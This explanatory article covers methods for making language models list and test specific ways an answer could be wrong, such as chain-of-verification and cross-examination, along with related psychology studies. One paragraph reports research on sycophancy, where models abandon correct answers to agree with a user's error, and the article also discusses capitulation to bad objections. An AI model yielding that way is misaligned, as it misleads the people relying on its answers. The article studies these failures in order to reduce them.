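# Having language models list specific ways a claim could be false before accepting it

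## What does it mean to list ways a claim could be false before accepting it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The user supplies a prompt, which is a question or an instruction, and the model continues from there. Its context is everything it has to work from at that moment: the prompt, any accompanying documents, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies.

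Language models can write text that is likely but false. Asked for politicians born in New York City, a model may list Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) takes the Clinton example from ChatGPT and describes the typical error as a plausible substitute, such as a similar name in place of the right one. A reader who doesn't already know the answer has little chance of spotting the error, because the false line reads just like the true ones around it.

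Before an answer is accepted, a model writes down specific ways it could be wrong and checks each one. Each of these is a failure hypothesis, a specific, checkable statement of how the claim could be false. For the claim that Clinton was born in New York, one failure hypothesis is that Clinton was born somewhere else, which can be checked in a biography. "There may be mistakes here" is too vague to count. People can do the same with their own answers, and psychologists have studied the effects.

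In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued that anyone who looks for confirmations can find some for nearly every theory. He held that evidence should count in a theory's favour only when it comes from a serious but failed attempt to refute it.

### Draft, list, check, rule

The procedure starts with a draft written by a model called the solver. The remaining steps are meant to catch errors in the draft, but they can't if the draft is too vague to be shown wrong. For example, "The function works well on typical inputs" is consistent with almost any test result.

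Next, a checker, the model that examines the answer, lists failure hypotheses. It may be the same model as the solver with a different prompt. It can work inside the original conversation or in a fresh context, a new session in which it sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. The worst problem at this step is a list that omits the true fault. Even if every later step then runs perfectly, the answer will still be wrong and will look better tested than it is. The checker is especially likely to omit the fault when it shares a blind spot with the solver, an error that both fail to see.

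Then somebody or something has to check each hypothesis. The checker may rely on its own recall and reasoning, or it may use an outside check, which is a document, a program run, a proof checker or anything else that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Either kind of check can mistakenly dismiss a real fault or report one that isn't there, which is a false alarm.

The last step is a ruling to accept, correct or reject the answer. Researchers call it self-correction when the solver revises its own answer, with or without outside information. A model can complete a sound check and then write a final answer that doesn't reflect it. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) names two ways in which a ruling on an objection fails. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer because of a bad objection. Stubbornness is starting with a wrong answer and still ending on a wrong one after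 an objection has supplied the right one. Fixing one failure can easily worsen the other, because a model could avoid all capitulation by never changing its answer, or all stubbornness by always giving way.

### A function that returns the median

Suppose a solver writes a short piece of code and claims that "this function returns the median of any list of numbers." The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values when the count is even. For a list of *n* items, the code halves *n*, rounds down, adds one, and returns the item at that position without sorting the list first.

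A checker might write three failure hypotheses, each with a test that would settle it:

| Failure hypothesis | Test input | Correct result | What the function does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails on an empty list | [ ] | A clear message that no median exists | Crashes, because there is no item 1 |
| It fails on an even number of items | [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | Returns 3 |
| It fails on unsorted input | [3, 1, 2] | 2 | Returns 1 |

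All three hypotheses turn out to be true, and the ruling should be to correct the function or to narrow the claim.

The choice of test matters as much as the hypothesis, because a test can reveal a fault only if its result depends on whether the fault is there. If the checker had tried [1, 2, 2, 3] for the even case, the function would have correctly returned 2. It also returns the correct value, 2, for the unsorted list [3, 2, 1]. A checker that used those inputs could truthfully report having tested even-length and unsorted lists, but it would have missed both faults.

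An empty list has no median, so it isn't obvious what a correct function should do, and if the function crashes, the solver could say that crashing was the intended behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* quotes his answer to this kind of excuse, which is that the parties must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Here that means writing down "a clear message" as the correct result before running anything.

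Suppose the solver repairs the code so that it sorts the list, averages the two middle items when needed, and gives a message for an empty list. The new version passes all three tests, but in many programming languages it is still wrong for some lists, because the sum of two very large middle items can exceed the largest number the machine can store, a possibility nobody listed. Or suppose a checker makes a specific, confident, but mistaken objection that a median has to be a member of the list, so 2.5 can't be the median of [1, 2, 3, 4]. It would be capitulation for the solver to give way and change the function back.

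### Three forms that a doubt can take

Methods differ in how they raise doubt about a claim. Some use a verification question, whose answer would expose an error in the draft but which doesn't assert that there is one. The standard example is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", which checks a claim that she was born in New York. It comes from chain-of-verification, a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes such questions, answers them and revises the draft. Answering the question doesn't require knowing about the New York claim, and the wording doesn't suggest a preferred answer.

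The drawback is that somebody still has to compare the reply with the draft, and the question may not quite match the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the reply is 1836, and they want the system to flag an inconsistency. But secession and annexation were separate events and both dates are right, so the flag would be a false alarm.

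Self-refutation is a blunter approach, in which a model argues against its own answer before settling on a final one. Abbasloo and Cheng do this in three turns. First, the model answers a question. Then, in a separate context, it sees the question and that answer and must dispute the strategy and reasoning, even where they look correct. Finally, it returns to its answering role and must state whether the objection stands before committing to an answer. Because the model must object every time, the existence of an objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong. The method's usefulness depends on what the objection contains and how well the model judges it.

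A counterexample is a case that meets a claim's conditions and shows the claim to be false. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write this out formally. A claim has conditions H and a proposition P, and it holds if every input *x* that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

H(*x*) ⇒ P(*x*)

A counterexample is an input *x*\* for which H(*x*\*) is true and P(*x*\*) is false. For the median function, H is "*x* is a list of numbers" and P is "the function returns the median of *x*". The list [3, 1, 2] is a counterexample to the first version of the code.

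Someone has to confirm that the claim covers the proposed counterexample and that the claim fails there. A list containing the word "cat" may well break a median function, but a claim about lists of numbers doesn't cover it. Confirming that the function gives the wrong answer requires a trustworthy source for the right one. Sinha and colleagues use problems that already have a correct solution, so they can run that solution and the program being tested on the same input and compare the outputs. Without a trustworthy answer, a checker who miscalculates the median by hand will wrongly reject a correct function. Similarly, measurement error in science can make a sound theory appear false.

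One valid counterexample disproves a general claim, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it, because an unlimited number of cases can remain untested. Counterexamples also apply only to general claims. "Clinton was born in New York" states a single fact, so there are no cases to search, and a verification question is more natural.

### "Are you sure?" and voting

Instead of listing ways a claim could be false, one could simply ask the model whether it is sure. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark built around that question, notes that the model takes in its previous answer as new input and responds again. Because the question names no specific fault, it gives the model no particular fact to look up or check to run. The model may drop a correct answer or repeat a wrong one.

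People also push back by naming a rival answer, as in "I think it's 2". *Not One Belief* (2026) separates this from a bare "I think you are wrong", because earlier experiments usually mixed the disagreement with the particular answer proposed. A failure hypothesis identifies where the reasoning went wrong and a test that would settle the disagreement, as in "You forgot to sort the list; try [3, 1, 2]". Neither of the other challenges does this, since even a rival answer shows only what someone else would prefer.

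Doubt expressed without a specific reason also carries a social signal, which can prompt sycophancy, meaning agreement with a person or a text beyond what the evidence supports. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found no consistent definition. The word covered anything from accepting a false claim to flattering the user or holding back criticism. The most studied behaviour, examined in 44 of the papers, was a model contradicting or abandoning a correct answer in favour of a user's error. This kind also matters most for a checking procedure, because an objection on a list can lead a model to abandon a correct answer just as a person's objection can.

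Another alternative is to ask the model many times and take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. They prompt a model to reason step by step, have it produce many solutions with some randomness in the choice of words, and keep the most common final answer. The hope is that correct reasoning leads to the same answer even by different routes, while mistakes lead to different ones.

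Majority voting can pick the correct answer even when the model is wrong most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point with a model that is right in only 30% of its attempts. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30 of 100 attempts, and the other 70 are spread evenly over fourteen different wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets five votes, so the correct one wins. But if 40 of those 70 attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by 40 votes to 30, and drawing more attempts makes the wrong outcome more certain.

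Voting never produces a statement of what might be wrong that someone could inspect afterwards. It also needs answers that a program can match. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, though they think it could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to measure whether two texts agree. Forty attempts at the median function would yield forty differently written programs, and something would have to decide which ones count as the same before the votes could be counted.

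Reasoning models blur these distinctions somewhat. Developers train these models to write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often includes checks, so a model may test the empty-list case without being asked. Asking for an explicit list of hypotheses still makes a difference, because a person or another program can then read them and see which ones the model checked.

### Scoring a checker, and the assumption underneath

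Precision and recall measure how well a checker finds faults. Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that are reported. The first version of the median function has three faults. If a checker reports trouble with even lists, which is real, and trouble with negative numbers, which is a false alarm, its precision is one half and its recall is one third. A checker that reports every fault imaginable has perfect recall but is close to useless, since someone must sort through the false alarms. The same measures apply to a solver's answers. If a model is asked for politicians born in New York and four of the five it names were born there, its precision is four fifths, while its recall depends on how many such politicians there are.

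All of these methods rest on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. Dhuliawala and colleagues state their version as a key assumption, which is that with suitable prompts, a model can plan how to verify its own work, carry out the plan and use what it finds.

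The multiplication example makes checking look easy, though, because it comes with a proposed answer and a mechanical test that catches any error. To refute a claim about "any list of numbers", a checker has to search for a list that breaks it. Sinha and colleagues argue that exposing a subtly wrong solution can sometimes be harder for a model than solving the problem correctly. Checking facts poses a different difficulty, since a model that lacked the right birthplace while drafting may still lack it while checking. For language models, the assumption that checking is easier than producing an answer therefore needs testing on each kind of task.

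## How does chain-of-verification work, and what did it gain?

Chain-of-verification (CoVe) uses a fixed series of prompts to have one model draft an answer, list what to check, check it, and then judge the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it in 2023 without giving the model a search engine or documents, so any gain had to come from facts the model had already learned in training.

### The politicians example, step by step

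The model is asked to name some politicians born in New York City. In the first step it answers as it normally would, and its draft list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.

In the second step, the model is given the request and the draft, and writes questions to test the draft's claims. Here it writes one question per name, asking where that person was born. In the third step, it answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens, which is part of New York City, and Bloomberg in Boston. In the last step, it uses the request, the draft and the answers to write a new list, which drops Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump, and puts Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez second.

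Every question in this example starts from a name in the draft, so the method is much better suited to catching names that don't belong than to finding politicians the draft left out.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B for most of their experiments. This open model from Meta had not been trained to follow instructions, so they began their prompts with a few worked examples of the step they wanted it to perform, and the model continued the pattern.

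### What each prompt can see

The third step has four versions, which differ in how much of the earlier text the model sees while answering the questions. This also determines how many prompts each version needs. The last column counts one prompt for the draft, one for planning all *n* questions, and one for the final answer.

| Version | What the model sees when it answers a question | Prompts for *n* questions |
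|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, and the questions and answers so far | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions, but not the draft | 4 |
| Factored | That one question | *n* + 3 |
| Factor+revise | That one question; a further prompt then compares the answer with the draft | 2*n* + 3 |

In the joint version, the model writes the questions and their answers in one pass, with the draft still in its context. If the draft contains the false statement that Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked for Clinton's birthplace, repeating the error the check was meant to catch. If the prompt contains only the question, the model has no false statement to copy and must answer from what it learned in training.

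The results fit this explanation. On lists of people by profession and birthplace, 29% of the names were right with the joint version and 36% with the two-step version. In the factored version, the model also answers each question without seeing its other answers, so one wrong answer can't affect the next. That seems to have added little. The factored version did slightly worse than two-step on those lists (32%) and about the same on a harder set (22% against 21%).

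The draft is never completely hidden, because the prompt that writes the questions includes it. A badly worded question such as "When did Clinton leave her native New York?" would carry the draft's error into the prompt that answers it, even though that prompt leaves out the draft itself.

Factor+revise adds an explicit comparison. For each question, a separate prompt shows the model one fact from the draft along with the question and its answer. The model labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent, and copies out whatever is consistent. In the other versions, the model has to notice a conflict and rewrite the text in the same step. On biographies, the only task where Dhuliawala and colleagues tried factor+revise, hiding the draft by moving from joint to factored raised the score by 2.9 points, and adding the comparison raised it by another 7.7.

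Both the comparison and the rewriting prompts label the model's own answers "From another source". This may help by making the model give the answers more weight. But the same model produced both the draft and the answers from what it learned in training, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources would be.

### Counting the prompts

With ten questions, factor+revise takes 23 prompts: one for the draft, one for the plan, ten for the answers, ten for the comparisons and one for the final text. In general, *n* questions take 2*n* + 3 prompts if a single prompt can plan them all. Biographies were planned sentence by sentence because the whole text with its worked examples was too long for one prompt. For a text with *s* sentences and *f* facts, Dhuliawala and colleagues give a worst case of 1 + *s* + 2*f* prompts, or 41 for a biography with 8 sentences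 and 16 facts.

CoVe's 41 prompts aren't unusual for a method that looks for inconsistencies. For the same biography, SelfCheckGPT, which draws several answers from the model and checks whether they agree, would need 37 prompts, and ChatProtect would need 73. CoVe's answering prompts don't depend on each other, so a computer can run them all at once, and the same goes for the comparisons. This shortens the wait, though the user still pays for every prompt.

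### Four tests on Llama 65B

The first test used 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", varying the profession and the city. The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which typically held about 600 correct names per question. The second test used 55 harder questions made from Wikipedia's category pages, such as requests for Mexican animated horror films or orchids that grow only in Vietnam. Each question had about eight correct answers. Both tests measured precision.

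The third test, MultiSpanQA, contains questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Dhuliawala and colleagues used 418 of them and withheld the documents that normally accompany them. They scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

The fourth task was to write biographies. These need another kind of measure, because a long text is rarely all true or all false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checked every one against a trusted source, which for biographies was Wikipedia. For a text *y*:

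f(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in *y*)

The FActScore is the average of f(*y*), as a percentage, over the requests the model doesn't decline. A biography with twelve atomic facts, nine of which Wikipedia supports, gets 75. A true fact that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the text, and a trivial fact counts as much as an important one.

| Task | Measure | Llama 65B alone | With CoVe | Best version |
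|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists | Precision | 0.17 | 0.36 | Two-step |
| Category lists | Precision | 0.12 | 0.22 | Factored |
| MultiSpanQA | F1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Factored |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 71.4 | Factor+revise |

These are large gains for a method that adds no information. But they come from the best version for each task, and picking one version in advance might have gained slightly less. The starting points were also very low. After CoVe doubled the precision on Wikidata lists, nearly two thirds of the names were still wrong.

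A language model with access to Wikipedia scored the biographies. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that CoVe lifted Llama 65B above PerplexityAI, a commercial system with a search engine, which scored 61.6. But when Min and colleagues had people check PerplexityAI's biographies, it scored 71.5, practically the same as Llama 65B's automated score with CoVe. The comparison between Llama with and without CoVe is more reliable, since any bias in the scorer should affect both scores similarly.

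### Why single questions go better than lists

The key finding is that the model was more accurate when asked about facts one at a time. Only about 17% of the names in its draft answers to the Wikidata questions were right. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked about each name in a separate verification question, the model answered about 70% correctly.

So the model often had the right birthplace stored and still wrote the wrong name, possibly because the two requests go in opposite directions. To list politicians born in Boston, the model has to go from a city to people, and any well-known politician with some connection to Boston is a likely next word. "Where was this person born?" goes from a person to a city, which is how biographies usually present the fact. CoVe's gains come from this difference. It also answers part of the worry that a model which lacked a fact while drafting will still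 lack it while checking, since a model can sometimes give a fact in answer to one question after getting it wrong in answer to another.

At a 70% success rate, 30% of the answers are still wrong, and a wrong answer can remove a correct name. If a politician was born in Boston but the model answers "Chicago", CoVe will tend to drop the name. The average draft had 0.59 correct names. If wrong birthplaces removed 30% of them, 0.41 would remain, close to the 0.38 that Dhuliawala and colleagues measured for the two-step version.

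### Open questions and yes/no questions

A verification question can leave the answer open, as in "Where was Clinton born?", or contain the claim, as in "Was Clinton born in New York?" Open questions worked better on the category lists, although yes/no questions remove the need to compare the answer with the draft afterwards. The factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes/no questions that the model wrote, and 0.16 with a fixed template that asked whether each item answered the original question.

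Dhuliawala and colleagues give two examples in which ChatGPT answered an open question correctly but agreed with a false answer when the question proposed one. Asked when Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, was born, it gave 29 July 1957, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also said that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington, but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it agreed and then named a hospital in Washington in the same reply.

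A yes/no question puts the claim back into the prompt, which defeats the purpose of hiding the draft. If that is why yes/no questions scored three points lower than open ones when the draft was hidden, the wording should matter less when the model can see the draft. The joint version fits this explanation, since both kinds of question scored 0.15. But with only 55 questions, the three-point difference could easily be partly chance.

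### How much correct content goes missing

A model can raise its precision by saying less, so it matters whether the facts CoVe removed were right or wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of correct content as relatively small. Readers can check this for biographies, where the paper reports the average number of facts per answer and the average score. Multiplying the two gives a rough count of correct facts, and the rest are incorrect.

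| Task | Right items, before and after | Wrong items, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (two-step) | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Category lists (factored) | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
| Biographies, Llama 65B (factor+revise) | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |
| Biographies, GPT-3 (factor+revise) | 7.1 → 6.2 | 8.5 → 2.8 |

The description is accurate for Llama's biographies, which on average lost about half a correct fact and almost four wrong ones. The explicit comparison seems to be the reason, because the same calculation for the plain factored version leaves only about 7.5 correct facts per biography. GPT-3's biographies, which a second model, InstructGPT, helped check, lost somewhat more of their correct facts, about an eighth.

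The description is too favorable for the Wikidata lists, where chain-of-verification removed more than a third of the correct names. The average list shrank from about three and a half names to one. Answers averaged 0.38 correct names, so at least 62 in 100 had none. Whether the shorter list is better depends on the use, since someone who will look up every name anyway may prefer the longer one.

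The category figures look best, but their table may contain an error. The counts of 0.52 right and 1.52 wrong would give a precision of about 0.25, but the reported figure is 0.22. The mismatch is much bigger for the two-step version.

On MultiSpanQA, the only test that measured recall directly, recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46. On these short answers, CoVe must have added correct items that the draft had missed, as well as removing false ones.

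FActScore can't settle the question for biographies, since Min and colleagues designed it to measure precision and not recall. They warn that a model can score higher by declining more often or by including fewer facts. At its strictest setting, SelfCheckGPT scored 76.5 on GPT-3's biographies, well above CoVe's 68.6, but it left only three facts in each biography, while CoVe left nine. Dhuliawala and colleagues have some evidence that length alone isn't responsible, since cutting another model's long biographies to ten sentences only raised the score from 41.3 to 42.7. But that result is weak evidence about a method that picks out the doubtful facts and removes them. *Do I Really Know?*, a 2026 paper on training models to verify facts, reports a similar trade-off in several rival methods, which cut wrong answers mainly by abstaining and lost many correct ones in the process.

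### The ceiling of the model's memory

CoVe can recover only facts that the model has stored but failed to use. If the model wrongly lists a person as born in a city, and also names that city when asked where the person was born, the check will match the draft and the error will remain.

This should hurt most on rare facts. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the biographies became more obscure. CoVe improved Llama's biographies of both obscure and famous people, but PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, still did better on the most obscure group. Dhuliawala and colleagues name retrieval as the obvious next step. Later work, including *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), uses documents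 to answer the verification questions.

The experiments also covered only directly stated facts. A question about someone's birthplace works well for verification because it has a short answer that stands on its own. A flawed argument or a one-sided summary may contain no false statement to ask about.

### Cross-examination between two models

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a method similar to CoVe, modeled on courtroom questioning. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The same model can fill both roles if given different prompts.

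The examination has three stages. First, the examiner receives the claim, for instance that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers. Next, the examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. Finally, it must declare the claim correct or incorrect. In the Hera example, the examinee answered the first question by saying that the god of marriage was Hymenaeus, which contradicted its own claim, and the examiner rejected the claim. An examination took six or seven questions on average.

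This method gives a verdict but, unlike CoVe, doesn't rewrite anything. Its questions can depend on earlier answers, whereas CoVe fixes its list of questions in advance. The claim being examined is also visible to the examinee, so the examinee can repeat itself, which the factored version of CoVe prevents.

Cohen and colleagues tested it on claims that models made when answering factual questions. With ChatGPT in both roles on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a majority vote over three examinations caught 81% of the false claims, and 85% of the rejected claims were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure had similar precision, 80%, but caught only 18% of the false claims.

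They credit the follow-up questions with much of the success. With GPT-3 on real search queries, the full method with three votes had an F1 of 78.0, compared with 68.3 without follow-ups. But a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so the voting may have made the difference there.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer during questioning. One such claim was that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six). When asked how many corners an octahedron has, the examinee said eight again and added a false detail about the edges that meet at each corner. The examiner has no contradiction to find when the examinee's false answers are consistent with its claim.

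They also asked the models to write false claims on purpose. ChatGPT rejected nearly 99% of those for TriviaQA, compared with 81% of its ordinary errors. Deliberate falsehoods are easier to catch because the model usually has the right answer available when it writes them. For the same reason, testing a checker on planted errors is likely to overstate how well it catches ordinary ones.

### Tests on newer models

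Llama 65B is now a very old model, and there seem to be few tests of CoVe on its successors. Two broad comparisons of self-correction methods include CoVe, but they focus on reasoning, mathematics and science, and neither repeats the list or biography tests.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged results over models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, CoVe raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0%. Asking the models to reason step by step, without verification, gave 83.3%. On a test of everyday knowledge, CoVe lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.0% to 78.5%. The largest gain was on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. But GPQA is normally multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%, and something was probably wrong with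 the baseline.

On three of the harder tests, CoVe corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, CoVe helps a model that is right half the time, but a model that is already right more than about 84% of the time would lose more right answers than it gained. The rates surely differ between tasks, but this is one reason to expect less from CoVe as models improve.

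In the newest comparison, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues ran the factored version on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, allowing up to ten rounds of correction. Over six tests of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 6.5. For five of the eight models, it was less than one point. The smallest model gained the most, and more than half of its gain came from the everyday-knowledge questions.

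This isn't quite a fair test of the original idea. In the version that Samanta and colleagues compared with their own method, the model answered each verification question without seeing the original problem. That works for a question about someone's birthplace, but a question about one step of a calculation may make no sense without the problem. The two largest models, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, can also reason at length before they answer, but in this test that stage was left empty.

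In a separate experiment, they kept the problem in view, hid only the solution, and compared this with a checker that read the full solution and judged it directly. On average, the direct checker caught 55% of wrong solutions and the other caught 59%, while both accepted 89% of the right ones. Results varied widely between models. With the solution hidden, Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model, went from catching 21% of its errors to 52%, but the smallest model fell from 77% to 54% and both GPT-OSS models got slightly worse. The two checkers also differed in whether they wrote out questions first, so it's unclear how much of the change came from hiding the solution.

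## Is naming reasons against an answer better than doubting it in general?

Listing specific doubts takes more work than telling a model to be careful, so it is worth doing only if it works better than a general warning. Psychologists compared the two in people decades before language models existed, and several methods for models borrow from their experiments. Many of those experiments measured confidence rather than accuracy, so they show whether people got better at knowing when they were wrong. That helps in deciding whether to accept an answer but doesn't by itself produce a better one.

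### Writing down contrary reasons

People tend to be overconfident in their answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that this happens because people lean towards an answer and then mostly recall what supports it. They had volunteers answer ten general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimate the probability that each choice was right. The volunteers did the same for another ten questions, except that they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer.

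On the ordinary questions, their confidence averaged 72.0%, but only 62.9% of their answers were right. Writing out the reasons shrank this gap from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Confidence fell a little and the share of right answers rose to 66.9%, though that rise could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. The table includes both experiments. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right, so lower is better.

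| What people wrote | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against | 9.1 → 2.8 points | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect, presumably because people already had one in mind. Since writing one also takes effort, this is evidence against the idea that the extra effort made people more careful. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both when people wrote only a contrary reason and when they wrote one reason of each kind, but only the first drop was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues were puzzled that adding a supporting reason seemed to remove the benefit, but there may be no real difference between the two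 groups.

In the first experiment, people who rated a contrary reason as strong were no less confident than people who rated it as weak. The exercise seems to have lowered confidence regardless of how strong the reason was. A checker that worked this way would doubt right answers along with wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such lists to judge particular answers.

The effect also doesn't always appear. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers listed reasons they might not achieve goals they had set for their cases, and their confidence was no better calibrated afterwards.

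### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) came closest to comparing specific doubt with general caution. It reports one experiment on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They had others consider the opposite, for example by asking whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favored the other side. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did.

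Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable, also suggests that naming specific reasons works better than general doubt. Koriat and colleagues describe earlier work in which warning people about the bias didn't reduce it, but having them explain how a different outcome could have come about reduced it greatly. People who are only warned learn that they may be biased, but they get nothing new to think about. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer similarly found that experts were less swayed by a suggested number after listing arguments against it.

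### A second guess, and an argument over how to score it

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured accuracy directly. They asked 101 students to guess the dates of 40 historical events and later had them guess again. Before guessing again, half the students had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and work out whether those reasons meant it was too early or too late. The other half guessed again without these instructions. The researchers averaged each student's two guesses for each event.

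Averaging can help even when the second guess is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1750 and the first guess is 1780. A second guess of 1700 is off by 50 years, but the average, 1740, is off by only 10. In general, if the true value is *T* and the first guess is too high by *e*, the average beats the first guess whenever the second guess lies between *T* − 3*e* and *T* + *e*. Thinking of reasons the first guess could be wrong should help by moving the second guess to the other side of the true value.

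Herzog and Hertwig measured how much accuracy improved when students' first and second guesses were averaged. The gain was 4.1 percentage points for students who had considered reasons their first guess could be wrong, and 0.3 points for those who had just guessed again. Averaging with another person's guess would have gained 7.1 points. The second guesses weren't reliably better than the first, so the benefit came from combining the two. Most self-correction methods for language models discard the first answer instead of combining it with the second.

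White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the same data and found no advantage to considering reasons. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those who had considered reasons. Averaging two identical guesses produces a gain of zero. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain over 40 questions, which was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply guessed again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and by this measure both groups improved by 5.1 years.

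In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They argued that people's reluctance to change their minds is a real effect that a measure should capture. That's reasonable, but the typical error after averaging fell just as much when people named no reasons, so the study only weakly supports the idea that naming reasons makes answers more accurate.

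### The premortem and its 30%

A premortem applies the same idea to plans. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a leader telling a team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of. The team then shares the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent at an earlier meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

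As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but it didn't assess the quality of those reasons. Klein cites the experiment and writes that this exercise "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%," but the result doesn't support the word "correctly." The figure has spread, including to a CUNY textbook that tells students imagining what could go wrong raises their ability to identify reasons by that much. The difference between more reasons and more correct reasons is crucial for a checker, because the extra reasons could all be false alarms.

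Collins describes two later studies that are more useful. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing drawbacks did. That is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence. Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel that didn't know which technique each team had used judged the risks the teams found. Premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and they better anticipated the hard-to-predict problems that had occurred in the real case. The second study is better evidence that the method finds real faults, though it covers only one scenario.

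### Two ways in which a list can mislead

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed several major branches, such as the ignition system, the share that people assigned to "other" only about doubled, when it should have risen about sixfold. Experienced mechanics also underrated the missing causes. Splitting one cause into two branches made it seem more important, so a checker that lists the same doubt in several versions could give it too much weight.

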